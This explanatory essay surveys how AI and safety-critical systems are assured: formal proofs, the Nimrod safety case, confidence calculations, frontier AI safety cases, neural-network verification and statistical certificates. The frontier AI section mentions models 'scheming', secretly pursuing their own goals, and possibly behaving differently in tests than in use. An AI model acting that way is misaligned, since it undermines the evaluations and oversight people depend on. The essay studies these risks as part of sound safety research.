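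ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for its Safeguarded AI programme. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA redirected the money to tools for writing and checking models and proofs. It later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the priority.

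Nora Ammann, the current director, writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which is due to end in late 2027, now aims to let large groups of AI agents produce verified software and models. ARIA is accepting proposals for security software with machine-checked proofs of its key properties. Teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each system. ARIA has not yet announced the winners of an earlier call for similar work.

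ARIA's stated reasons for the change are the pace of AI progress and the urgency of cybersecurity, not a failure to model physical systems, and it hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices later. Because of the change, the programme's next results will come mainly from software, where the surroundings are easiest to model. Those results could show that AI makes proofs much easier to produce, but they would be little evidence of whether anyone can build a good enough model of a street.

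### Safe components that are unsafe together

A system can be unsafe even if every assumption about each of its components is true. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves this for systems made of *capabilities*, which are things a component can do.

Suppose the bracket company has two agents. The first can read confidential drawings but can't send anything outside the company. The second can email anyone but can't read the drawings. Neither can leak a drawing alone, but if they share a folder, the first can copy a drawing into it and the second can email the copy to someone outside the company.

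In Spera's model, a rule lists the capabilities that together produce a new one. Here the only rule is:

{read drawings, send email} → {leak a drawing}.

The *closure* of a set of capabilities, cl, is everything that the set can eventually produce under the rules. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Then:

- cl({read drawings}) = {read drawings}, which is safe.
- cl({send email}) = {send email}, which is safe.
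- cl({read drawings, send email}) = {read drawings, send email, leak a drawing}, which is unsafe.

The result depends on the rule needing both capabilities at once. If every rule needed only one capability, the two agents could reach nothing together that neither could reach alone.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new and security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. These combinations seem to be common. In 900 recorded tasks where AI agents used several tools, 42.6 percent included a step that needed two or more capabilities together, though this figure counts ordinary dependencies, not dangerous ones.

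The result undermines any guarantee that engineers reach by checking each component alone and assuming the whole is safe, but it doesn't affect a proof about the whole system. For example, a proof about a guard that tracks confidential data, like the one built by Sistla and colleagues, covers both agents if all their emails pass through it. Spera also shows that engineers can pool the agents' capabilities and check the combined set, which a computer can do quickly, though finding every minimal dangerous combination in advance can take far longer. Either way, the check finds only dangers that follow from rules somebody has written down.

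Engineers can also combine separate proofs if they list each proof's assumptions about the other components and someone checks them. Suppose one guard in the vehicle controls braking and another controls steering, and each proof assumes that all of the tyres' grip is available to its guard. Each guard works on its own, but when the vehicle brakes on a bend, braking and steering share the grip, so neither assumption holds and the vehicle may slide into the truck.

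### A smaller part to trust

Despite these objections, a proof reduces how much people have to trust and shows them where to look for bugs. After finding the 16 bugs, Fonseca and colleagues built tests aimed only at the specifications, the verification tools and the connecting code, and these tests detect 13 of the 16. They would probably find a smaller share of new bugs, since the team designed them with these 16 in mind. IronFleet, the system with the fewest unproved components, had no bugs in its connecting code, which suggests that extending the proofs helps.

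Verified software has also withstood deliberate attack. Ammann cites HACMS, a US military research programme in which verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, held up against sustained attacks on real systems, one of them a helicopter designed to carry a crew.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. Hatfield-Dodds is right that this moves the problem, but that can help a lot. With a guard, engineers have to ask whether the brakes reach 4 m/s², whether the laser is accurate to within a metre, and whether the monitor ever misses a deadline, instead of whether a network with millions of parameters will ever drive into a truck.

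Engineers can test each of these assumptions separately and keep checking them while the vehicle is in use. If a hard stop on a wet morning reaches only 3.5 m/s², the vehicle can record that the assumption was false and lower its speed limit before it encounters a truck. Nobody has a comparable measurement for whether a chatbot's advice is harmful, so a proof about a chatbot would leave people with a question about as hard as the original one.

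## Whether assurance cases reveal unsafe systems

When a proof depends on assumptions about brakes or sensors, engineers usually defend those assumptions in an assurance case. A well-presented case can persuade its readers that an unsafe system is safe. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel most likely overflowed during the refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe. The design flaws that made this possible were introduced between about 1969 and 1989.

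Three organisations worked on a safety case for the Nimrod aircraft between 2001 and 2005. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

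Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the review's executive summary, which criticises all three organisations:

- BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot pipe, had both labels. At the handover meetings, the company deliberately did not tell its customer how much work remained.
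- The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and later classed H73 as "tolerable".
- QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that none of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base helped prepare the case, and very few knew it existed.

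BAE Systems' reports listed H73 as unresolved. Anyone who read them could have found the gap, so a better notation or a longer document would probably not have helped. An independent reviewer didn't help either, because the reviewer didn't read the reports.

Haddon-Cave found similar problems in other military safety cases. Some were the work of consultants who had never seen the equipment, and many gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. A former railway inspector had already told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

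Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable". He recommended replacing them with shorter "risk cases", which the armed forces would write themselves with the help of crews and maintainers. The guide for inspectors from the UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, includes the shortcomings he found.

The Nimrod inquiry shows that a safety case can give people false confidence. We can't tell from it how often this happens, because no one holds an inquiry when a safety case prevents a crash.

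### Confirmation bias

*The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) raises the problem of confirmation bias, which could affect careful engineers too. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and to interpret unclear evidence as supporting it. People who write a safety case know from the start what conclusion they are supposed to reach, so they may collect evidence that the system is safe and overlook evidence that it isn't, without intending to mislead.

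This can be worse when engineers write the case after finishing the design, because admitting a serious problem could then mean an expensive redesign. Haddon-Cave quotes a warning from the safety researcher Tim Kelly about the "apologetic safety case", in which developers explain why a fault is acceptable so that they don't have to fix it.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that Leveson's criticisms match the main problems Haddon-Cave found. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) says researchers have shown that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

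In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson, a former North Sea safety regulator, disagrees with parts of Leveson's argument. He accepts that confirmation bias is a real concern, but says this is why British and Australian offshore rules rely on a regulator to challenge each case. He thinks Leveson pays too little attention to the regulator and too much to the Nimrod. He also points out that it is just as hard to show that following detailed rules makes a system safe.

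In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, another specialist reports seeing no systematic bias. The specialist adds that some companies present the same arguments about the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to regulators who require safety cases. This is one person's experience, and someone who shared the bias might not notice it. But if companies do use the same arguments for both, confirmation bias may be a problem for certification in general.

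Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil and gas, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that she gives no source for this and that North Sea data don't support it. But the data he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the safety-case rules, so they can't show whether the rules affected accident rates.

### What studies have measured

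A few studies have looked at whether the arguments in real safety cases are sound. Greenwell, Holloway and Knight examined three cases from industry in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* and found a significant number of logical fallacies. A common fallacy is to draw a general conclusion from one example, such as claiming that a detector works at night because it worked on one dark street. Three cases are too few to estimate how common fallacies are in safety cases. A bad argument can also have a true conclusion, so we can't infer from the number of fallacies how many of the systems were unsafe.

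There is little evidence on whether reviewers agree with each other. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, describe an experiment by Cyra and Górski in which 31 master's students rated steps in arguments twice on a five-point scale. A student's two ratings typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 points, depending on the kind of step. The experiment did not measure disagreement between reviewers, and experienced assessors might be more consistent than students.

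The evidence on whether safety cases make systems safer is weaker still. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call it poor in *Safety Cases*, although all three develop safety-case methods. They consider reports of large projects that used safety cases successfully to be little more than detailed anecdotes. The main review of the subject relied on published literature and interviews about people's own experiences.

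Wilkinson quotes a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra for the UK safety regulator, which found good support for the idea that safety cases improve how companies identify and control hazards. For some companies, preparing the case was the first time they had examined their operations so systematically. Views were mixed on whether it improved safety culture, and some companies questioned the cost. But Vectra was reviewing perceived benefits, which people who have spent years on safety cases may overestimate.

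Better studies are hard to do. Companies keep most safety cases confidential, and none is likely to pay to assure the same system twice so that researchers can compare methods. Major accidents are too rare to use as a measure. Habli and colleagues suggest observing how engineers use safety cases, then testing rival explanations of what the cases do, including unfavourable ones. They want to know whether a safety case prevents more harm than other safety work would for the same money.

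None of these studies measured how often reviewers of a safety case notice that a system is unsafe.

### Putting a number on confidence

Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to calculate how convincing an assurance case is. In most of these methods, an assessor scores how well each piece of evidence supports its claim. A formula then combines the scores, level by level up the argument, into a score for the top claim.

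Graydon and Holloway, who worked at NASA, examined 12 such methods. They reproduced the original examples where they could, then changed some inputs to see whether the results still made sense. They found an implausible result for nine of the methods. Two of the other three had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third had an example that didn't suit the test.

One of the nine was a method by Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng that uses a Bayesian network. In their example, a system is safe because engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. This argument works only if there are no other serious hazards, so Graydon and Holloway varied the confidence that the hazard list was complete:

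| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% (the original example) | 89.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% |

Someone who is almost certain that the list is incomplete has no good reason to be 86 percent confident that the system is safe.

Another method, by Ayoub and colleagues, had a different problem. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 21 hazards, where there was strong evidence that engineers had failed to eliminate one of them. The score for the whole system fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, because the good evidence about the other hazards outweighed the bad evidence. When they described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the score dropped to 0.08 and the argument went from acceptable to unacceptable.

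Graydon and Holloway accept that these inputs may be unusual and that the methods may work well on typical cases, but say that the people who propose a method have to demonstrate this. The evidence was limited. Besides the student experiment, it included a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that one method would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway worry that a precise figure could make people trust a weak case more.

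### Deductive steps and recorded doubts

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose a stricter way to write assurance cases, partly to counter confirmation bias. In many existing cases, the smaller claims make the larger claim likely but don't imply it. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive wherever possible.

This usually means adding a claim that the engineers had taken for granted. "We have eliminated hazards A and B" implies "we have eliminated every hazard" only if A and B are the only hazards. Once engineers state that A and B are the only hazards, they need evidence for it. In the assurance case for the vehicle's obstacle detector, the same rule would have exposed the assumption that misses are independent.

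Bloomfield and Rushby also want engineers to ask whether they would have seen the same evidence if the claim were false. If *c* is the claim and *e* is the evidence, one measure of the evidence's weight is

[*P*(*e* | *c*) − *P*(*e* | not *c*)] / [*P*(*e* | *c*) + *P*(*e* | not *c*)].

This is close to 1 for strong evidence, 0 for evidence that is equally likely either way, and negative for evidence against the claim.

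The Nimrod's 30 years of successful flying illustrate the measure. Suppose a design flaw would destroy one aircraft in the fleet every 60 years on average, a figure invented for this example. The chance of 30 years without such a loss would be about 0.61 with the flaw and 1 without it. The weight is then (1 − 0.61) / (1 + 0.61), or about 0.24, so the record would be only weak evidence that the flaw did not exist.

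Engineers must also search for *defeaters*, which are reasons the argument might fail. Some show that the evidence is inadequate, for example because engineers tested an earlier version of the system. Others contradict the claim directly. Engineers record each defeater and either resolve it or explain why they accept the remaining doubt. A case can still succeed with some residual doubts, provided that people have examined and deliberately accepted each one.

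A separate team can also write a *countercase*, which argues that the system is unsafe. This reverses the effect of confirmation bias, because the team succeeds by finding a problem. A countercase needs only one good argument. For the Nimrod, showing that leaking fuel could reach a hot pipe would have been enough.

Deductive steps also make confidence easier to calculate. If the claims at the bottom of the argument are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the confidence in each. With 20 claims held at 99 percent confidence, the total confidence is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. This method avoids the implausible result in the hazard-list example, since 0.1 percent confidence that the list is complete would limit the total to 0.1 percent.

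But the result can depend on how engineers divide the hazards. If they replace one claim held at 80 percent confidence with 19 claims at 80 percent, all resting on the same evidence, multiplying the confidence levels gives 0.8¹⁹, or about 1.4 percent. Multiplying is a mistake here because the claims are not independent. Bloomfield and Rushby say that dependent claims need a more detailed model, and in most cases they prefer grades such as "low" and "high" to numbers when judging evidence.

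In 2020, they reported some success in training engineers to use these ideas, but had not yet evaluated the full approach on major systems. The Nimrod suggests that recording defeaters helps only if the person who decides about them understands the danger and has the authority to ground the aircraft. H73 was in effect a recorded doubt, and the ministry's team called it tolerable.

### Cases that update automatically

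Haddon-Cave also complained that safety cases sat on shelves while the aircraft aged. The problem is greater for a learned component that developers retrain every week. Xiaofei Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (2026) proposes a safety case that software keeps up to date.

Each test produces a small machine-readable record containing the property tested, a description, the measure used, the result, the test conditions and a link to the evidence. The record also includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the component, so engineers can check that the result belongs to the version they are about to release. When developers combine or change components, rules determine what happens to the records. If the results no longer meet a written safety policy, the software blocks the release. Zhao built a prototype and applied it to a system that answers questions by looking up documents.

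This could prevent a company from relying on results for an old version, but the rules for combining results also need evidence. In one of Zhao's examples, two image classifiers vote, and their accuracies under deliberate attack are 0.8 and 0.6. The suggested rule gives the pair the lower score, 0.6, which Zhao calls conservative. But if the classifiers fail on different images, both might be right on only 40 percent of images, so a system that acts only when both agree could give the right answer less than 60 percent of the time.

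Automatic updating also doesn't reveal a hazard that nobody included in the policy.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers and governments have recently taken up safety cases for *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), one of the papers that started this work, cites the use of safety cases in nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method.

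Feakins and colleagues mainly criticise frontier AI safety cases for concentrating on the decision to release a finished model. Developers test the model, find no dangerous behaviour, and argue that it is safe to deploy. In aerospace, an engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to explain how their choices of training data and training methods reduced each risk, and to keep updating the case until they retire the model.

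Critics also find problems in how AI assurance cases define hazards and present arguments. One influential definition covers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A model that has learned the wrong goal might cause much less harm, so it isn't clear when its developers would have to treat that goal as a hazard. One case cites evidence that an AI poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but doesn't explain why that evidence is enough.

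Feakins and colleagues would start with a standard risk assessment, in which developers remove each hazard or reduce its risk, and record any risk that remains. A named risk owner would then decide whether to accept that risk or spend more to reduce it.

For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon because its training data contains relevant information, and the dataset is too large for developers to remove all of that information. Developers could train the model to refuse such requests, add another safeguard because that training is imperfect, and record the risk that remains. In Feakins and colleagues' example argument, the evidence for each hazard covers development, release and the period after release.

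AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raises a more basic objection, similar to Leveson's. He argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case would collect evidence about risks throughout development. That would help if it led developers to look for problems while they could still change the model. But the record in other industries is not strong evidence that it would, since Habli's earlier paper found so little research on whether safety cases work.

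The proposal also needs a way to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, and Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI lacks the established standards other industries use for this. They mention a training method that OpenAI and Apollo Research reported could reduce *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. The developer might accept the rest as residual risk. To do so responsibly, the risk owner would need to know how much harm the remaining scheming could cause, and whether a model that hides its goals behaves the same way in tests as in use.

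## What can be established about the learned component itself

A guard can contain a learned component's errors only if it has another way to find out what is happening. The vehicle's guard has a laser detector that works without learning, so it can stop for a truck that the network misses. But a laser can't read the colour of a traffic light or tell whether a person at the kerb is about to cross, so the vehicle has to rely on the camera and the network for those tasks.

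Aircraft that land by camera have the same problem. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) points out that an error in finding the runway carries through to the estimate of the aircraft's position and could compromise the whole landing guidance. Radio landing aids and GPS can provide an independent check, but camera systems may one day replace them.

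A program can still check whether the runway corners the network reports are geometrically consistent, meaning they fit some possible position of the aircraft. This catches impossible answers, but it might miss an error such as marking the corners of a parallel taxiway, because those corners could also fit a possible position.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) says that assurance of a neural network often consists mainly of testing it on data held back from training. But testing alone cannot show the absence of errors, according to DO-178C, the standard for software in commercial aircraft.

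### Why "detects every pedestrian" has no formal specification

To prove a property of a network, engineers have to specify a set of inputs and the outputs that are acceptable for them. To prove that a network detects every pedestrian, they would have to define the set of all images that contain a pedestrian in terms of pixel values, which nobody can do. Such a definition would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, so the network would be unnecessary.

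Labelled photographs don't solve this, because the labels cover only the images in the collection. People also disagree about some of the labels, for instance when only a pair of legs is visible behind a parked van. Bensalem and colleagues call the resulting error the Bayes error, and no amount of training removes it.

By contrast, "the output does not change within this small region" has a complete formal specification. If *x* is an image and *N*(*x*) is the network's answer, the network is *locally robust* at *x* when:

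for every image *x*′ with |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel value *i*, *N*(*x*′) = *N*(*x*).

With the usual 256 brightness levels, ε = 1/255 means each value can go up or down by at most one level. Even for a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, that region contains more than 10^1,400 images, so nobody could test them all.

Local robustness requires a network to give the same answer for all images near *x*, but that answer doesn't have to be right about whether there is a pedestrian. A network that gives the same answer to every image is locally robust everywhere, and if a network is wrong about *x*, robustness only guarantees that it gives the same wrong answer nearby. A proof of robustness is therefore useful only around images where somebody knows the right answer.

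Networks with a few meaningful inputs can have better specifications. ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, uses networks with five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft. An engineer can write a rule that covers every combination of those inputs within stated ranges.

### Propagating bounds through two neurons

Suppose a tiny network decides whether there is an obstacle from the brightness of two patches, *x*₁ and *x*₂. It has two neurons, each of which computes a sum and replaces a negative result with zero:

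*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

The network reports an obstacle if the score *s* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ + 0.1 is positive. For *x*₁ = 0.6 and *x*₂ = 0.4, the score is 0.3. To prove that the answer is the same for every input within ε = 0.05, a verifier works forward through the network:

- *x*₁ is between 0.55 and 0.65, and *x*₂ is between 0.35 and 0.45.
- *x*₁ − *x*₂ is between 0.1 and 0.3, and so is *h*₁.
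- *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 is between −0.1 and 0.1, so *h*₂ is between 0 and 0.1.
- *s* is at least 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.1.

The score is always positive, so the property holds for every input in the region.

With ε = 0.1, the same steps give a lower bound of 0 − 0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1, which is too low to prove the property. The bound is loose because it combines the smallest *h*₁ with the largest *h*₂, and no single input produces both. The verifier can then prove the property by splitting the problem into two cases. If *x*₁ + *x*₂ is at most 1, *h*₂ is zero and *s* is at least 0.1. Otherwise, *s* = (*x*₁ − *x*₂) − (*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) + 0.1 = 1.1 − 2*x*₂, which is also at least 0.1 because *x*₂ is at most 0.5.

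With ε = 0.2, it is false. The input *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 0.6 gives a score of −0.1, and the network no longer reports the obstacle.

Each neuron whose output could be either zero or positive can double the number of cases to check, so 300 such neurons could in principle require 2³⁰⁰ cases. Modern verifiers avoid most of this splitting into cases by calculating tighter bounds, and they use graphics processors to check many cases at once.

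### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Every year, research teams enter their verifiers in a competition to prove or refute properties of neural networks within a time limit. The table gives the results of the 2026 winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, on six of the benchmarks described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

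| Task | Size of each network | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice (ACAS Xu) | 300 neurons | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 parameters | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Finding an object in a 52 × 52 image | A much-reduced version of a standard detector | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Sorting small photographs into 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 127 | 33 | 40 |
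| Sorting large photographs (VGG16) | 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 0 | 36 | 9 |

When researchers first tried to verify the ACAS Xu networks in 2017, some property checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 checks within the 116-second limit for each.

The aircraft-part benchmark comes from the manufacturer Collins Aerospace. Its networks take up to 800 sensor values and estimate how long a part, such as a bearing or pump, will last. Some of the properties limit how far the estimate may move when several readings change by 5 to 40 percent. Others require the estimate to move in a consistent direction as readings shift, or to stay within a stated range whenever the inputs are within theirs. Seven tools settled all 62 properties. The 17 refutations gave engineers specific inputs to investigate,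 though some may not indicate dangerous faults, since some of the permitted changes were large.

Bensalem and colleagues wrote in 2023 that verifiers could handle only networks with few neurons or properties in which few inputs change. The VGG16 result shows that size alone no longer prevents a proof, although some of its 18 properties allow only one pixel to change. The traffic-sign result shows that ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. The best of those networks recognised 96 percent of German signs, but alpha-beta-CROWN found a slightly altered image that changed the answer in 36 of 45 cases and did not prove robustness in the other nine.

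Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Anyone can check a refutation by running the counterexample through the network, but the tools currently provide no way to check a claimed proof. On a benchmark of small image networks, ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while alpha-beta-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's designers had already removed the cases where they could find a counterexample, so the competition was unlikely to expose a false claim of proof.

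Ladner and colleagues want every tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check. Such proofs would also help people trust verifiers written by AI. Two researchers used the coding agent Claude Code to build the runner-up, vibecheck, in two months, and the organisers found no incorrect answers from it.

### How much of the world the proofs cover

The regions in these proofs are very small. One benchmark tests whether a network still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre, and alpha-beta-CROWN proved that it does in 93 of 100 cases. At 30 miles per hour, the vehicle's camera moves 1.3 metres between images, 130,000 times as far.

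Accuracy falls as the regions grow. Ladner and colleagues report results on small photographs in ten categories for networks trained to be easy to verify. With ε = 2/255, one network classified 83.5 percent of the photographs correctly, and a verifier proved that the correct answer was robust for 66.0 percent. With ε = 8/255, the figures for a network of the same design were 57.2 and 35.5 percent. The true robust shares could be slightly higher, because the verifier sometimes ran out of time.

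Researchers sometimes have to simplify the task too. To verify a network that looks for runways, *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) shrinks the images to 32 × 32 pixels and replaces the task of locating the runway with a yes-or-no question. It also leaves out images in which the runway covers between 1 and 25 pixels, so the hardest cases, such as a distant runway, are probably missing.

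Another way to cover more conditions is to verify the network together with a second network that generates the camera image. One competition benchmark does this for an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. The second network's four inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent other variation in the scene. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved that the controller's output stays close to a simple formula in 59 of 60 regions of those inputs, and disproved it in the other. This result is much closer to a claim about taxiing than a proof about limited pixel changes would be. But it covers only images that the second network can generate, and someone has to judge whether a real camera would record anything else, such as a wet taxiway at sunset.

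### Statistical certificates

When a proof can't cover enough inputs, engineers can sample them and put a limit on the failure rate. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, call the quantity to limit the *residual risk*:

residual risk = the average of *f*(*x*) over scenarios *x* drawn from *P*(*x*; φ, π).

Here *f*(*x*) is 1 if scenario *x* ends in failure and 0 otherwise, φ describes the system and π describes its environment. A deterministic proof would have to show that *f*(*x*) is 0 in every scenario. He and colleagues instead ask for a proof that the residual risk is below a threshold, such as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for an aircraft or 10⁻⁴ per item for a robot that handles goods.

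Like the zero-failure bound, a limit on this risk no longer holds if the model or its surroundings change, because the samples came from the old φ and π. Retraining changes φ, so different scenarios end in a crash. Retraining can also change what other people do, since a vehicle that brakes more sharply gives the driver behind less time to react. Moving the vehicle to another city changes π.

Sampling in a simulator has this problem from the start, because the simulator uses estimates of φ and π. Suppose it never produces 1 in every 1,000 real scenarios, and the system fails in all of those. The real risk is about 0.001 higher than the simulated risk, however many runs the engineers make. For this reason, He and colleagues consider simulation alone unreliable. They propose a research plan, and its success depends on someone bounding the difference between simulated and real risk.

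Some certificates need few assumptions about the network. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* applies *conformal prediction* to runway detectors. This method adds a margin to each box the network draws. Engineers might take 999 labelled images, measure how much each box would have to grow to contain the whole runway, and use the 950th smallest figure as the margin. If a new image comes from the same distribution, its figure is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th, so the margin is large enough with at least 95 percent probability. That probability is an average over all images, so it could be much lower in haze.

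Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want regulators to use statistical certificates to approve AI systems. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The regulator sets an acceptable failure probability δ and a range of disturbances, such as glare or a scratched lens.
2. The developer samples images from one category, such as "pedestrian", and keeps those that the network classifies correctly.
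3. Software makes random disturbed copies of each image and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer.
4. If these values follow a normal distribution, perhaps after a transformation, the fitted curve gives the probability that a disturbance changes the answer.
5. The developer averages the probabilities and adds a margin for sampling error. The network passes if the total is at most δ.

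This separates the political question of how much risk to accept from the measurement. A regulator can also repeat the test without seeing inside the network. Levy and Perl require a new certificate whenever the developer materially updates the system or its operating domain changes, and their certificate doesn't cover inputs outside the declared range.

Their main example is an emergency-braking system with a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, but they don't report a measured failure rate for it. The method seems unable to reach that limit. The margin in step 5 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which for a margin *t* and 99 percent confidence requires

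*n* = ln(100) / (2*t*²) images.

A margin of 0.01 requires about 23,000 images, and a margin of 10⁻⁹ requires 2.3 × 10¹⁸. Processing that many at a billion images a second would take about 73 years.

Step 4 has a similar problem. On a normal curve, a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations from the mean, but a sample of 1,000 rarely extends much beyond three. A test for normality can therefore check the middle of the curve but not the far tail, where the relevant failures lie. When researchers compared the method with exact calculations on the ACAS Xu networks, its estimates were within 1 percent. This is good evidence that the method works for failure rates of a few percent, but almost no evidence that it works for rates of one in a billion.

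Step 2 also leaves out every pedestrian that the network misses even without an added disturbance. A developer would have to measure those misses separately and include them in the total.

### Different failure rates in different situations

*Distribution shift* means that a system's inputs in use come from a different distribution than its training or test inputs. An overall failure rate does not predict the effect of such a shift. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) therefore divides the operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night, and keeps a separate estimate for each.

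If the network detects *r* of *n* people in a situation, their estimate of the detection rate is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2), and their measure of uncertainty is 2/(*n* + 2). With no data, the estimate is one half and the uncertainty is 1. They tried this on a recent object detector, YOLOv12, with photographs taken from cars:

| Situation | People detected | Estimated rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
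| All situations together | 16,101 of 24,650 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear weather, daytime | 2,758 of 4,242 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 of 375 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 of 22 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall figure gives almost no information about detection in fog, although it looks very certain. If the 22 people count as independent trials, the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate in fog is roughly 8 to 45 percent, so the detector is almost certainly worse in fog. Several of them may have been in the same photograph, though, which would weaken the evidence. The low rates also include people who were far away or mostly hidden, and Herd and colleagues count missing a distant pedestrian the same as missing one directly ahead.

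Estimating the detection rate separately for each situation helps when familiar situations become more or less common. Engineers can multiply each rate by the new frequency of that situation and add the results. For example, they should expect a fleet that drove half the time on clear days and half on rainy nights to detect about 61.6 percent of people. But the method can't correct for a situation that nobody listed, or for a change within a listed situation, such as a new style of dark winter coat.

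It also depends on knowing which situation the vehicle is in. When the situation is uncertain, the software splits each result between the possible situations, so a miss might count as 0.8 of a failure in fog and 0.2 of one in clear weather. Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled some clear-day results as fog, and the estimate for fog rose noticeably because there was little real fog data to outweigh them.

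Two other limits matter for a system in long service. Old results count as much as new ones, so the estimates can stay high after performance has declined. The number of situations also multiplies with every new condition. Ten conditions with three values each give 59,049 situations, most of which would have hardly any data.

### What engineers may conclude from each kind of evidence

The same evidence supports a narrow formal claim and a broader claim in an assurance case, which then has to justify the extra step:

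| Evidence | Formal claim | Claim in an assurance case |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of local robustness | Around these images, no change up to ε alters the answer | Slight image noise seldom causes a miss, if the images represent real use |
| Proof over ranges of meaningful inputs | The output obeys the rule for every input in those ranges | The component avoids this error, if the rule captures the requirement and the sensors are accurate |
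| Proof that includes an image-drawing network | The rule holds for every image that network can draw within the stated ranges | The rule holds for the real camera, if comparisons with real images support this |
| Statistical certificate | With stated confidence, this version's failure rate is below the bound for the sampled distribution | The failure rate in service is acceptable, if the conditions match and monitoring would reveal a change |
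| Test results for each situation | A separate bound for each situation with enough independent trials | The system may operate in the well-tested situations, if it can recognise and avoid the others |

An AMLAS case would combine several of these. Developers could prove robustness around the test images, measure the miss rate in each kind of weather, and restrict the system to conditions where both results are good.

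None of this makes a network suitable as the simple, "possibly perfect" channel in Littlewood and Rushby's argument. Bensalem and colleagues think a claim of possible perfection is implausible for any learned model in a real application, because failures are too easy to find.

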